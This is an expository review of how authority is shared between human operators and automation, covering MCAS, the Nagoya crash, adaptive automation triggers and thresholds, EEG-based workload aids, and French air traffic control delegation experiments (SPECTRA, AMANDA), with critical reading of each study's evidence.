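The pilots formally had an override, since they could cut power to the motor that MCAS was using. But Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual, and the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but could not turn the trim wheel by hand at the speed they were flying. An override is of little use if the pilot doesn't know what to override or can't fly the aircraft afterwards. Boeing's revised software compares readings from both sensors and normally acts only once per event.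 Pilots can also counter it by pulling back on the control column.

In 1994, an Airbus A300-600R crashed at Nagoya, Japan, without a sensor fault. According to Inagaki, the pilot accidentally ordered the autopilot to go around, meaning to abandon the landing and climb away. He still wanted to land, so he pushed the controls to descend. He knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not cancel it properly. The autopilot treated his push as a disturbance and corrected for it, so he pushed harder. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

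The autopilot was carrying out a command from the pilot, while the pilot was continuing his approach to the runway. Either could have flown the aircraft safely alone. The design allowed both to apply opposing commands, so each countered the other with stronger inputs.

### The authority-conflict experiment

*Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) offers a way to describe such a fight by distinguishing three degrees of authority over a resource, such as the steering of a robot. An agent with access can use the resource when it is free. An agent with pre-emptability can take it from the other, and an agent with a control guarantee can keep the other from taking it back. If human and machine both have pre-emptability, they can take control from each other indefinitely.

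The French researchers created such a conflict on purpose. Thirteen people supervised a ground robot searching for targets. When it found one, the operator had to take over and steer the robot to identify the target. While the operator was concentrating on this, the experimenter triggered a battery failure, and the robot began returning to base by itself.

The screen showed the change in three places. The battery symbol turned from green to orange, the control mode blinked from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Back to base" appeared. Nine of the thirteen operators missed all three signals. An eye tracker showed that they kept looking at the camera picture, and they went on trying to identify the target while the robot tried to return to base. The researchers call this attentional tunnelling, which means focusing so narrowly on one task that a person ignores even alarms.

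In a second experiment with eleven people, the screen replaced the camera picture for four seconds with a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. Nine people immediately gave control back. The other two said they had understood the message but thought they had enough time to continue before the battery ran out.

The groups were small, and the robot's operators were not in danger. Still, the contrast suggests that interrupting the person's view may be more effective than adding another alarm. But removing a pilot's view for four seconds during a false alarm could cause an accident.

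The machine need not override the operator in every conflict. *Authority management in human-robot systems*, by Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), proposes software that detects a conflict and then changes either the robot's behaviour or the operator's. Both this software and a designer who writes a fixed rule in advance need a way to determine whether the robot or the operator is right.

### When machine authority is defensible

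Lack of time is the best reason to let a machine act without consent. Auto GCAS takes control only when a collision is imminent, and by then an unconscious or disoriented pilot can't use that control effectively. MCAS did not require a comparable emergency before it acted. The Lion Air pilots countered it for several minutes, long enough for a better-designed system to detect their opposition and stop.

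The trigger must also be reliable enough for the stakes. In the take-off example, machine authority is worthwhile only if hesitation does more harm than acting on false alarms. To make that comparison, designers need to know how often their system will intervene without good reason, as well as how many people it might save. They should not let one sensor trigger a dangerous action if a second sensor is available to check it.

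The harm from a machine's mistake depends partly on what the machine is allowed to do. A needless 5 g pull is unpleasant and may ruin an attack run, but the pilot can usually continue the flight. A system that keeps pushing the nose down because of one false reading can cause a crash. Emergency authority should therefore be limited to a particular action and end when the danger has passed.

It is harder to say whether the human should always have an override. An override protects against a wrong map or a broken sensor, but it can bring back the human error the machine is meant to prevent. A pilot who can overrule an automatic decision to continue a take-off, for example, can still abort too late. After the plant experiment, Inagaki proposed an extra level of automation, 6.5, at which the computer announces what it will do and then does it, with no chance of a veto. This level makes sense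 only when nobody could use a veto well in the time available. Otherwise there should be an override, and operators should have practised using it. In either case, operators need to know in advance whose command takes priority.

Amy Pritchett, a professor quoted by Aerospace America, warns that most autonomous systems cannot detect when they have reached their limits and alert a person. Someone therefore has to watch for failures. Designers who give a machine emergency authority have to define in advance the conditions for using it, and make the machine return control to the operator, or not take it, when its data are doubtful.

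These conditions suit emergencies that a sensor can detect and a single action can resolve. They are less useful for a controller who has ten minutes to deal with a dozen conflicts, which is enough time to solve any one of them but perhaps not all twelve.

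## The case for a machine that shifts tasks as conditions change

An air traffic controller with a dozen conflicts and ten minutes to solve them needs help, but may have almost nothing to do an hour later. Some conflicts may go unsolved in the rush if designers leave them all to the controller, but giving them all to the computer leaves the controller watching a screen during the quiet hour. Adaptive automation is meant to avoid both problems by moving work between the controller and the computer as the load changes.

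*Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, set out the benefits supporters hoped for. Pilots who regularly got tasks back might keep the awareness and manual skills that fixed automation seemed to erode, and would still have help when workload peaked. The report acknowledged that hardly anyone had tested this and that design advice rested mostly on "armchair" analysis.

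Supporters want the computer to start the change because, as Rouse argued, an overloaded operator may be too busy to ask for help. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, quotes Rouse's criteria that such an aid should help more when performance would otherwise become unacceptable and take less effort to interact with as the work gets harder. Human colleagues often adjust their help without being told. Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, note that people in a team can often tell how busy the others are. Automation usually can't tell, so it may interrupt a busy operator with something minor.

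### The reallocation loop

Adaptive automation works somewhat like a thermostat, with workload in place of temperature:

1. The computer collects evidence of how busy the controller is, such as the number of aircraft in the sector, the delay before the controller answers a call, or electrical activity in the brain.
2. It turns this evidence into an estimate of workload.
3. It compares the estimate with a limit, and takes over a task or gives one back if necessary.
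4. It tells the controller what has changed, then measures again.

The computer's help affects the next workload measurement. If the computer takes over three conflicts, the controller's workload drops, and based on the new estimate, the controller may no longer appear to need help.

### What triggers a change

The simplest trigger is a critical event, one that designers expect to overload people, such as a group of new targets on a radar screen. Inagaki describes three responses. Under emergency logic, the computer acts without the operator's approval. Under executive logic, it makes all the preparations and the operator approves the final step. Under display logic, it takes over the display work it classes as noncritical so that the operator can concentrate on the rest. Inagaki puts executive logic at level 5 and the other two at level 7 or higher. Display logic ranks that high because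 the computer alone determines what is noncritical.

The US Navy's Aegis ship defence system has a small set of rules that determine how it operates in combat. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode, the computer carries out the weapon-delivery process, but the operator has to press the fire button. In fully automated mode, the system defends the ship without the operator, because some attacks leave too little time for a human response. This last mode gives the machine the kind of emergency authority described in the previous section. The allocation of authority is adaptive because the mode can change.

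Event triggers are easy to build because the system only has to detect the event. But designers who use them assume that the event will overload whoever is on duty, and Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) point out in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* that it may not. An experienced controller might manage ten aircraft more comfortably than a tired colleague manages six. Designers also have to predict which events will matter, and in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) doubted that anyone could list them all.

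Measuring the operator lets the machine respond to that person's actual state. The computer can watch for errors or slow responses, but by the time these appear, performance has already slipped. Someone who mostly supervises automation also does very little that the computer can measure. Monitoring a less important task can give an earlier warning, since a busy person may neglect that task first. So can sensors that continuously record heart rate, pupil size or brain activity, though they can be expensive and may react to brief fluctuations that don't matter. The same reading may also mean that one operator has attention to spare and another is at the limit.

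Models of the operator are meant to predict overload. One type treats a pilot as a single clerk serving a queue of events that need attention, in which a large steering error goes straight to the front. Another type predicts which tasks will interfere with each other, on the theory that two verbal tasks compete more than a verbal and a spatial one.

A third type tries to infer what the operator intends. It compares the operator's actions with a set of known scripts, looks for a plan that would explain any actions that don't fit, and treats the rest as possible errors. A controller's unusual but sensible solution may match none of the scripts, and the software may then mistake it for an error and try to correct it.

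Combining triggers can cover some of these weaknesses. Scallen and colleagues favoured a mix of the pilot's performance, the pilot's state and the condition of the aircraft. In air traffic control, a combined rule might hand a conflict to the machine only if traffic is heavy and the controller is responding slowly.

### Why one threshold is not enough

If a computer uses the same workload threshold to take over tasks and to return them, authority can switch back and forth repeatedly. Suppose the computer estimates a controller's workload every ten seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, takes over some conflicts when the estimate is above 60, and returns them when the estimate is below 60. If its help reduces workload by 15 points, a controller at 66 drops to 51 and gets the conflicts back, which raises the estimate above 60 again.

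A better rule uses two thresholds and a minimum dwell time, which is how long an allocation must last before it can change:

```
holder = CONTROLLER
last_change = 60 seconds ago

every 10 seconds:
    W = estimated workload
    if now - last_change >= 60 seconds:
        if holder == CONTROLLER and W > 65:
            holder = COMPUTER
            last_change = now
            notify controller
        else if holder == COMPUTER and W < 45:
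            holder = CONTROLLER
            last_change = now
            notify controller
```

The invented figures below show both rules during the same busy spell. "Next" means who handles the extra conflicts for the following ten seconds.

| Time (s) | Workload without help | One threshold: estimate | Next | Two thresholds: estimate | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 56 | Controller | 56 | Controller |
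| 10 | 64 | 64 | Computer | 64 | Controller |
| 20 | 66 | 51 | Controller | 66 | Computer |
| 30 | 68 | 68 | Computer | 53 | Computer |
| 40 | 65 | 50 | Controller | 50 | Computer |
| 50 | 67 | 67 | Computer | 52 | Computer |
| 60 | 63 | 48 | Controller | 48 | Computer |
| 70 | 58 | 58 | Controller | 43 | Computer |
| 80 | 57 | 57 | Controller | 42 | Controller |

The conflicts are reassigned six times in under a minute with one threshold, but twice with two. At 70 seconds the estimate is low enough for the computer to return them, but the dwell time delays this until 80 seconds.

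The gap between the thresholds, here 20 points, needs to be larger than the relief the computer provides. Otherwise the computer will return the work while demand is still high and have to take it again after the dwell time. The dwell time also means that if traffic surges just after the computer has returned the conflicts, the controller has to wait up to a minute for more help. Designers could waive the wait in an emergency.

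Scallen and colleagues predicted this kind of flipping and proposed a minimum time between changes, which they called a moratorium. They also described another cause, that the effort of regaining manual control might push workload high enough to trigger the automation again.

One experiment tested how rapid switching affects people. Six pilots, with an average of about 3,700 flying hours, did three tasks in a simulator: keeping a moving crosshair on a target, managing fuel and watching for faults. The crosshair task alternated between pilot and computer every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, at three levels of difficulty. The automation sometimes failed, so the pilots had to monitor it.

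Pilots tracked the target best on the 15-second cycle and significantly worse on the 60-second one, although the researchers had expected the shortest cycle to be the most disruptive. The pilots reported more mental effort and time pressure on the shortest cycle, but these differences fell just short of statistical significance. Fuel management and fault monitoring didn't change with cycle length.

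Pilots on the 15-second cycle may have done better simply because they never had to track for long. In the first 15 seconds after the pilots took over, cycle length made no difference to their tracking, and their errors built up later. The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that very short cycles are disruptive, and Inagaki repeats this. The pilots did find the switching moderately distracting, and three of the five who completed a questionnaire said they could not perform at their best immediately after taking over. But the measured performance does not show that short cycles made them worse. The computer also switched control at fixed intervals, whereas in a real adaptive system the changes would come when the pilot was struggling, and might be harder to absorb.

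Slower switching caused no measurable trouble in a 1991 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. Twenty-four non-pilots did three similar tasks in half-hour sessions, with control changing every ten minutes. They performed better while one of the functions was automated, and no worse after manual control returned than before. The benefit faded with practice and was statistically reliable only early on. Participants reported only about 40% of the small deviations they were supposed to notice in the automated functions. The researchers took this as evidence that people were still supervising the automation, but more than half of the deviations went unreported.

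### Triggering help from brain activity

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, built a system for air traffic control that measured controllers' mental workload and triggered automation in response. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As mental work gets harder, slow theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen, and the slightly faster alpha waves further back tend to weaken.

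The participants were twelve student controllers finishing three years of training in Toulouse. Each first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic while wearing the electrodes. The software cut the recordings into two-second segments, measured the strength of the theta and alpha waves, and learned which measurements best separated easy from hard. It then calculated an index for each person:

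workload index = 30-second average of (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b)

Each f is the strength of the signal at one frequency and electrode, each w is the weight the software learned for it, and b is a constant. The researchers also set a threshold for each student. In tests on the calibration data, the software classified easy and hard traffic correctly about 75% of the time.

This system had only one threshold, and the 30-second average kept it from switching too often. The researchers chose that length with controllers and human factors experts as a compromise between stability and speed.

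When the index rose above the threshold, the computer changed the radar screen to show only critical alerts, hide aircraft that were irrelevant to the sector, highlight whichever aircraft was calling on the radio, and use a more noticeable animation for collision warnings. The students still made every decision.

Each student then worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with the aids available and one without. Both began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones. The aids came on more often during the hard part (p = 0.04), as intended. In the hard part, the workload index was lower with the aids available (p = 0.04). The students also operated the interface faster when the aids were available (p = 0.045).

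The students' own workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two scenarios (p = 0.068), although Aricò and colleagues treat the ratings as confirmation in their discussion. The p-values of the significant results were all only just below 0.05, and the group was small. The study shows that this kind of loop can work in a realistic simulator, but not that the brain signal was necessary, because the students might have done just as well with the better display on throughout.

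### Surprise, wrong estimates and being watched

An operator who doesn't know why the computer has taken over a task may not know what it will do next. A more sophisticated rule for shifting tasks makes this more likely. Two situations may look the same to the controller but fall on opposite sides of a threshold, so the computer takes over the conflict in one and leaves it to the controller in the other. If the controller guesses wrong about who has the conflict, nobody may be handling it. Billings and David Woods, whom Prinzel quotes, called adaptive automation as it then existed "a potentially serious threat" to the authority that pilots need to keep a flight safe.

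Designers reply that the operator and the computer should exchange information about their planned actions. Inagaki compares two ways of doing this. Operators can tell the computer their plans, which gives a more precise shared understanding but adds to their work. Or the computer can predict their plans from a model, which adds no work for them but causes new surprises when the prediction is wrong. A display that always shows whether the controller or the computer is handling each conflict would be a sensible minimum, though the controller would still have to look at it.

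The estimate may also be wrong. In *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020) argue that workload remains poorly defined after decades of research, and that measures of it often give conflicting results. Boehm and colleagues cite a driving study in which a brain measure was much less sensitive to workload than the drivers' own ratings or a simple reaction test.

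Operators also fail for reasons other than overload. A bored operator's mind may wander, and a determined one may persist with a plan that no longer makes sense. Reducing the workload would not help the first and might not help the second. Dehais and colleagues therefore propose detecting each of these states and matching the response to it. For example, the robot operators who missed three signals of a battery failure needed an interruption more than a lighter workload.

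Timing is another difficulty. Boehm and colleagues had people refuel a fleet of three, five or seven simulated drones while pressing a pedal whenever they felt a buzzer, which went off every few seconds. Slow or missed responses indicated that a participant had little attention to spare. Workload changed within seconds, too fast for a 30-second average to track. A system that reassigns tasks quickly enough to catch such peaks may keep switching them back and forth, while a steadier one will often respond too late.

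One proposal is to predict workload from what is happening in the task. Knowing only that an event had occurred helped little, but measures of how well people kept track of fuel levels predicted their responses much better.

This could also meet the objection that people dislike wearing sensors and having a computer monitor them all day. Operators would need the buzzer test only while researchers developed the model, and afterwards the software could work from ordinary task data. Boehm and colleagues tested their models on people whose data they had not used to build them, so a new operator might never need to take the test. But the software would still monitor what operators did, and some may object to that as much as to the sensors. A model built from other people's data may also fit a particular operator badly.

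In *Adaptive Automation: status of research and future challenge*, Bernabei and Costantino (2024) reviewed 181 documents and found only scattered practical applications of adaptive automation in manufacturing. They credit the researcher Chris Miller with observing that people appreciate what it offers but still want to be in charge.

The 1992 Navy report described a compromise that many designers already favoured. The computer would propose a change in the allocation and need the pilot's consent to make it, except when failing to act would have immediate and dire consequences. But the proposal would arrive when the pilot was busiest, which is the problem Rouse wanted to avoid. It would be easier to decide beforehand which tasks the computer should take and how it should do them.

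## The case for delegation by the human: air traffic control experiments in France

Researchers at the University of Valenciennes came to delegation gradually, in experiments with French air traffic controllers that began around 1990. At first they let a computer take over whole conflicts between aircraft. Problems with that led them to have the controllers choose the strategy and the computer work out the details.

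Two controllers manage each sector of French en-route airspace. The radar controller watches the traffic, talks to the pilots and resolves conflicts. The planning controller agrees with neighbouring sectors how aircraft will enter and leave, looks ahead for conflicts, and tries to keep the radar controller's workload manageable.

### Allocation by a rule or by the controller

The first system, SPECTRA V1, simulated only the radar controller's job. It included a conflict solver called SAINTEX, an expert system that other French engineers had designed for night traffic, when aircraft can cross a sector in a straight line. SAINTEX could deal with two aircraft in level flight by turning one of them. Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation between Humans and Machines*, describe how it worked:

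1. SAINTEX projected the aircraft's paths forward to find conflicts, and picked out those it could solve.
2. For each of these, it displayed the turn it would order and the deadline for handing it the conflict.
3. If it received the conflict, it sent the turn to the aircraft at the right time.
4. Once the aircraft had passed each other, it sent a second instruction to put the diverted one back on course.

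The researchers compared two ways of allocating the solvable conflicts. In explicit mode, a form of adaptable automation, the controller began with all of them and could pass any to SAINTEX or take it back. In implicit mode, a form of adaptive automation, the computer estimated how demanding the current tasks were. When the estimate exceeded a limit, the computer gave SAINTEX the solvable conflict with the nearest deadline, and the controller could not reverse the decision.

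Nine qualified controllers each worked through three scenarios, one without help and one in each mode. Each scenario had 40 to 50 aircraft an hour and about 20 conflicts. Eight controllers rated their workload highest without help. Of those eight, four had the lowest workload in implicit mode and four in explicit mode. The number of near misses per conflict was also highest without help, and it was lowest in implicit mode.

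The qualified controllers still preferred explicit mode. In her doctoral thesis, *Coopération Hommes-Machines dans les procédés complexes*, Lemoine Pacaux (1998) reports that they admitted implicit mode was more effective but were frustrated that they couldn't take a conflict back, especially since they would be legally responsible for an error.

Six civil aviation engineers with little experience of live control also took part. Like the other group, they performed worse in the mode they preferred. They preferred implicit mode because it spared them the work of allocating conflicts, but they performed better in explicit mode, where they could give SAINTEX more to do.

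The order of the scenarios makes the comparison less reliable. Everyone worked first without help, then in explicit mode and finally in implicit mode, so the qualified controllers may have improved partly because they were getting used to the simulator. Practice explains the engineers' results less well, since they did worse in implicit mode than in explicit mode.

Both modes also had faults that more practice would not have fixed. In explicit mode, radar controllers had to plan the division of work as well as resolve conflicts. Implicit mode could leave an easy conflict with the controller during a calm moment, shortly before a hard one arrived that only a human could solve. By then it was too late to reassign the easy one.

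### Letting a colleague allocate

Rouse had objected that an overloaded person has the least attention to spare for instructing an aid. SPECTRA V2 addressed this by letting someone else instruct the aid. Planning controllers already tried to protect their radar colleagues from overload, so the researchers gave them a part in allocating conflicts.

A program called PLAF helped them by predicting the traffic for about the next thirty minutes. It treated each conflict as a task with an earliest start, a deadline and a duration, and looked for periods when the radar controller would not have time for every task. Suppose three conflicts must be resolved between 20:50 and 20:55 and each needs two minutes of attention, which makes six minutes of work in a five-minute period. If SAINTEX can solve one of the conflicts, PLAF gives it that one, and the controller has time for the other two. If SAINTEX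 can't solve any of them, PLAF warns the controllers that they need to reduce the load another way.

PLAF could act before the radar controller was in difficulty, unlike a system that responds to signs of strain, and nobody had to wear sensors. But its forecasts depended on traffic behaving predictably, as it did in the simulator.

Three pairs of qualified controllers tested the system at the control centre in Reims. They handled about sixty aircraft an hour, many more than the rules allow in a real sector. Each pair worked in three conditions:

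- without help
- in explicit mode, in which either controller could allocate conflicts to SAINTEX
- in assisted mode, in which PLAF allocated them and only the planning controller could change the result

This time the researchers varied the order. Lemoine Pacaux counted the occasions on which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow:

| Condition | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
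| Without help | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Explicit mode | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Assisted mode | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

No pair did worse with more help, but the advantage of assisted over explicit mode was only three errors, and the third pair showed none. Fuel use and transit times did not differ clearly between conditions, and the workload ratings showed no pattern.

It is also uncertain whether the allocation of conflicts reduced the errors. Each scenario contained about thirty conflicts that SAINTEX could not solve and only six that it could. The controllers saw predictions of upcoming conflicts only in the two conditions with help, and those predictions may account for much of the improvement. The controllers' conversations fit this explanation, since the controllers planned further ahead when they had the tools and reacted less to whatever had just appeared on the screen.

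The radar controllers accepted losing the power to allocate. They said their planning colleagues had more information, received it earlier and perhaps had more time. Every five minutes, both controllers also rated how busy the radar controller was. The planning controllers' ratings were somewhat higher than the radar controllers' own but followed the same trend, so a colleague may be able to judge when help is needed. But the simulation had removed much of the planning controllers' normal work, such as negotiating with neighbouring sectors. Lemoine Pacaux pointed out that planning controllers in a real control room might not have time to allocate conflicts.

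### Signs of complacency

Lemoine Pacaux coded what controllers said about working with the machine. In explicit mode, where the radar controllers had a say in what the machine did, 13% of their contributions expressed disagreement with it, compared with 4% in assisted mode, where they had no say. She concluded that people judge a machine's proposals more critically when they are involved in allocating its work.

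The planning controllers could still change the allocation, yet their disagreement also fell, from 7% to 3%, so loss of authority can't be the whole explanation. PLAF may have made choices that both controllers found sensible.

Other signs are mixed. Radar controllers admitted that they had not read SAINTEX's proposed turns, because they knew roughly from their training what it would do, but also said they kept checking its actions. In assisted mode, the controllers did less work diagnosing the traffic situation. Lemoine Pacaux thought this might mean the job had become easier, but warned that nothing in the data showed anyone was managing the traffic as a whole.

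Less checking did no visible harm in the experiment, and assisted mode had the fewest errors. But the scenarios contained no storms, equipment failures or unresponsive pilots, which are the kinds of problems that make complacency dangerous. The controllers thought SAINTEX would be useful only in ideal conditions.

### Two aircraft or three

A more basic difficulty was that SAINTEX worked on pairs of aircraft, whereas a controller might include a third aircraft in the same problem because the best way to separate the first two depended on it.

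Suppose aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B is flying north, both at 480 knots and the same altitude, and they will reach the same point in ten minutes. Aircraft C is level with A and flying parallel to it, 15 nautical miles to its right. The table gives the smallest distance between each pair, in nautical miles, for two possible turns by A.

| Action | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
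| No turn | 0 | 15 | 11 |
| A turns 15° right and passes behind B | 15 | 2 | 11 |
| A turns 15° left and passes ahead of B | 15 | 15 | 11 |

The two turns are equally good for A and B alone, but turning right takes A across C's path and much too close to C.

SAINTEX's designers guarded against this by making it reject any conflict that interacted with another flight. That was safe, but it left the controller without help on the harder problems, where help would have been most valuable.

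The safeguard also could not account for everything the controller had in mind. Suppose C is flying below A and B, and the controller intends to let it climb to their altitude in a few minutes. SAINTEX has no information about this plan, so it classifies A and B as an ordinary two-aircraft conflict. If SAINTEX is given that conflict, it handles only part of the controller's problem and may turn A towards the space the controller was saving for C. The controller must then change the plan for C or take the whole conflict back.

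Even if SAINTEX had been able to solve conflicts between three aircraft, its definition of a conflict could still have differed from the controller's, either over whether a fourth aircraft was involved or over which three belonged together. Allocating whole tasks works well only if the person and the machine divide the work into tasks in the same way.

Planning controllers had also asked to be able to change when SAINTEX would send an instruction or how it would resolve the conflict. In SPECTRA they could only accept SAINTEX's solution or keep the conflict themselves.

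### Delegating a strategy in AMANDA

The group's next project, AMANDA, gave controllers those choices. In *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems*, Debernard, Guiost and colleagues (2009) distinguish task allocation, in which the machine performs a task entirely in its own way, from delegation, in which it follows a strategy that the human has designed.

AMANDA's solver, STAR, could therefore take on some of the functions involved in a conflict without taking the whole conflict:

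| Function | A conflict given to SAINTEX | A conflict in AMANDA |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which aircraft belong to the problem | SAINTEX | The controllers, though STAR can add aircraft |
| Choosing a strategy | SAINTEX | The controllers |
| Calculating the turn and its timing | SAINTEX | STAR or the controllers |
| Sending the instruction | SAINTEX | The controllers, or STAR if they delegate it |

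With the same three aircraft, the work might go as follows:

1. A controller groups A and B into a cluster, which is a set of aircraft that form one problem.
2. The controller adds a directive, such as "turn A behind B", without specifying an angle or a time.
3. STAR calculates a range of paths that follow the directive. It chooses one according to the controllers' preferences, the distance between the aircraft, the number of instructions, and the number and size of the deviations.
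4. STAR turns the chosen path into delayed instructions, for example that A should turn 15° right at 22:35. It finds that this would bring A too close to C, so it adds C to the cluster as a warning.
5. The controller can now choose another strategy for A, add a directive for C, or tell STAR to ignore C and handle that aircraft personally.
6. When the controller is satisfied with the solution, he or she can send the instructions or delegate them to STAR, which checks again for new conflicts before sending anything.

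The controllers keep the authority to decide what the problem is and how to approach it. STAR can alert them to something they have missed, but it can't replace their strategy with its own. Guiost and colleagues explain that the designers reserved strategic decisions for humans to avoid conflicts between human and machine decisions.

Delegation, unlike allocation, also requires a controller to form a strategy early and clearly enough to enter it into a computer. Debernard and colleagues acknowledged that controllers often begin with only a rough idea and refine it as the situation becomes clearer. The software therefore had to accept partial decisions, such as a cluster without a strategy or a strategy without a precise instruction.

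### The common work space and disagreements

Controllers who work together develop a shared understanding of the traffic, which the researchers call a common frame of reference. Much of it is never written down. To let a machine use it, the AMANDA team put the main parts on a screen that both controllers and STAR could read and change. This common work space showed the clusters, directives, delayed instructions and predicted paths.

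Before building the system, the researchers studied how controllers cooperate without a machine. Six teams took part, each with one planning controller and two radar controllers. The researchers assigned each aircraft to one radar controller, who alone could instruct it, so the two had to cooperate whenever their aircraft were in conflict.

When the controllers' views of a situation differed, they could settle the matter in three ways. In negotiation, they exchanged reasons until one changed position. In acceptance, one gave way to save time or to make the other's work easier. In imposition, one insisted. The teams used negotiation in 23% of cases, acceptance in 19% and imposition in 58%.

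These figures describe disagreements between people, and nobody has shown that controllers would settle disagreements with STAR in the same proportions. But they suggest that a busy controller has little time to negotiate with a machine. Negotiation takes more effort than the alternatives, and traffic in the experiment was heavy.

Strategy was the subject of 75% of the negotiations, whereas the controllers more often imposed their views about facts, problems and exact solutions. That supports leaving strategy to people, at least with the software of the time. Controllers can persuade each other with brief references to things they both understand, and Debernard and colleagues thought it very difficult to give a machine that ability.

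STAR supported only limited negotiation. It could show that a plan affected another aircraft, and the controller could respond with a new directive or a geographical limit. If the disagreement remained, the controller could impose a solution, even by telling STAR to leave an interfering aircraft out of its calculations. This protects the controller's authority, but it also lets a mistaken controller dismiss a correct warning.

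The teams that discussed problems early had fewer disagreements later. One team said little at first and then had to sort out its differences shortly before the aircraft would have come too close. A work space that encourages people to record problems early could therefore be useful even if a machine carries out none of the instructions.

### The AMANDA evaluation

Six professional controllers, working in three pairs, tested the complete system for two days per pair. The scenarios lasted 45 minutes and contained 36 to 42 aircraft, twice the usual number. Each pair worked in three conditions:

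- A: the controllers had the common work space, but STAR was disconnected.
- B: the planning controller defined the clusters and the strategies. The radar controller could accept, change or refuse STAR's solution, and decided whether to delegate it.
- C: the planning controller defined only the clusters, and the radar controller chose the strategies and decided what to delegate.

The controllers created clusters for 93% of conflicts. When STAR was available, they added a directive or a delayed instruction to 75% of the clusters. They delegated 63% of these clusters to STAR, but only 24% of the delegated clusters completely, so STAR handled about one cluster in nine from the first instruction to the last.

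In many of the other cases, STAR sent the first turn and the radar controller sent the aircraft back on course. STAR waited until it could keep the aircraft 12 nautical miles apart, twice the standard of 6, and the controllers did not want to wait that long. Debernard and colleagues took these interventions as a sign that the controllers were still monitoring the conflicts properly, but STAR's wider separation was also creating work for them.

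Complete delegation was most common in condition B, especially for problems with three aircraft (45%, against 30% for two). SAINTEX could not handle three-aircraft problems. The numbers are small, but they are the study's best evidence that letting controllers define the problem made the machine useful for harder work.

Delegation did not measurably reduce the controllers' workload, and it increased workload in condition C, where the radar controller also had to devise the strategies. Workload ratings were significantly higher in C than in A, but did not differ significantly between A and B or between B and C. Guiost and colleagues nevertheless report that the assessments showed a decrease in workload due to delegation and shared information. The ratings don't support that, although the controllers did send fewer instructions to aircraft in condition B because STAR was sending some of them.

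The extra effort went into operating the work space. In condition B, the planning controllers were busier than in A. The radar controllers' activity stayed about the same, as they gave fewer instructions to aircraft but did more work on the clusters. In C, the radar controllers were busier than without STAR. They also found the interface awkward, and entering a strategy took too many steps. A better interface might make delegation easier, though the experiment can't show by how much.

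Fuel consumption was lowest without STAR in 66% of cases, but only by 1 to 2%. The researchers attribute this to the 12-mile margin, since keeping aircraft further apart usually requires longer detours. A smaller margin could fix that and might also persuade controllers to let STAR complete more of its tasks.

Guiost and colleagues report that the automatic conflict alert never sounded, even with twice the normal traffic. This is impressive, but it is little evidence for delegation. Condition A already included the common work space, and no condition used ordinary control room equipment for comparison. The result may owe more to the work space or the skill of the six controllers than to STAR.

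### How little three pairs can show

Each AMANDA pair worked in each condition only once, with a different traffic scenario each time. The researchers rotated the conditions and scenarios so that no condition always came first or had the easiest traffic. This removes some bias, but a single unusual session can still change the average considerably. This is also true of SPECTRA V2, which had the same number of pairs.

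Debernard and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few controllers for reliable statistics. For workload they used the rank-based Wilcoxon test. If it compared each of the six controllers' ratings in two conditions, it could find a difference at the usual 5% level only if all six ratings changed in the same direction. The test could therefore miss a real improvement for five of the six controllers, so the lack of a measurable reduction in workload doesn't prove that delegation can't reduce it.

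No experiment compared AMANDA directly with SPECTRA either. Their solvers and screens differed, as did the traffic and the controllers in the tests. The case for delegating a strategy rather than allocating whole conflicts rests mainly on the researchers' finding that SPECTRA's units of work did not match the controllers'. The AMANDA results show that professional controllers could delegate strategies in heavy simulated traffic, but not that doing so was safer or less tiring.

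The most useful comparison may be between conditions B and C. In both, humans chose the strategy and decided whether to delegate. The arrangement seemed to work better when the planning controller chose the strategy and the radar controller judged the result. Delegation may therefore be better suited to a team with one member who has time to think ahead than to a single operator who is already busy.

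### Playbooks

In the United States, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed a related approach they called a playbook. The name comes from team sports, where a coach calls a play by name and the players know what it involves and adapt it to the situation. Similarly, an operator and a machine can share a set of named plans, each made up of smaller tasks. The operator calls one and may specify some of its details, and the machine works out the rest.

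The operator can choose how much to specify each time. For the converging aircraft, a controller could call "separate A and B". With a little more time, they could add that B must not turn, or that A must pass ahead of B. At the most detailed level, the controller could specify the exact turn and when to make it, so that the machine only has to send the instruction.

Giving more detailed instructions is more work for the operator but makes the machine's actions easier to predict. AMANDA also let controllers enter a precise instruction instead of a strategy, but they could not simply tell STAR to separate two aircraft and let it choose how. A playbook would allow this when the choice doesn't matter to the controller. But a busy controller may use the shortest command even when the choice does matter, as it would if aircraft C were nearby. The machine would then choose the strategy, much as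 SAINTEX did.

A playbook also needs plans that suit the situations operators face. Designers can prepare plans for common problems, but an unusual emergency may fit none of them. The operator then has to build a plan from smaller pieces, which takes time, or do the work without help.

### Later work

The Valenciennes group's ideas have since spread beyond air traffic control. *Layers of shared and cooperative control, assistance, and automation* (Pacaux-Lemoine and Flemisch, 2019) combines them with research on automated vehicles and gives examples from aviation, driving, robotics and manufacturing.

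The CODA project revisits how to delegate tasks in air traffic control when conditions change. Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues, from research institutions in Toulouse and Amsterdam, specify rules for moving tasks between a controller and a digital assistant. The rules cover only non-critical support tasks, so the assistant has a much smaller role than SAINTEX or STAR had in the simulator.

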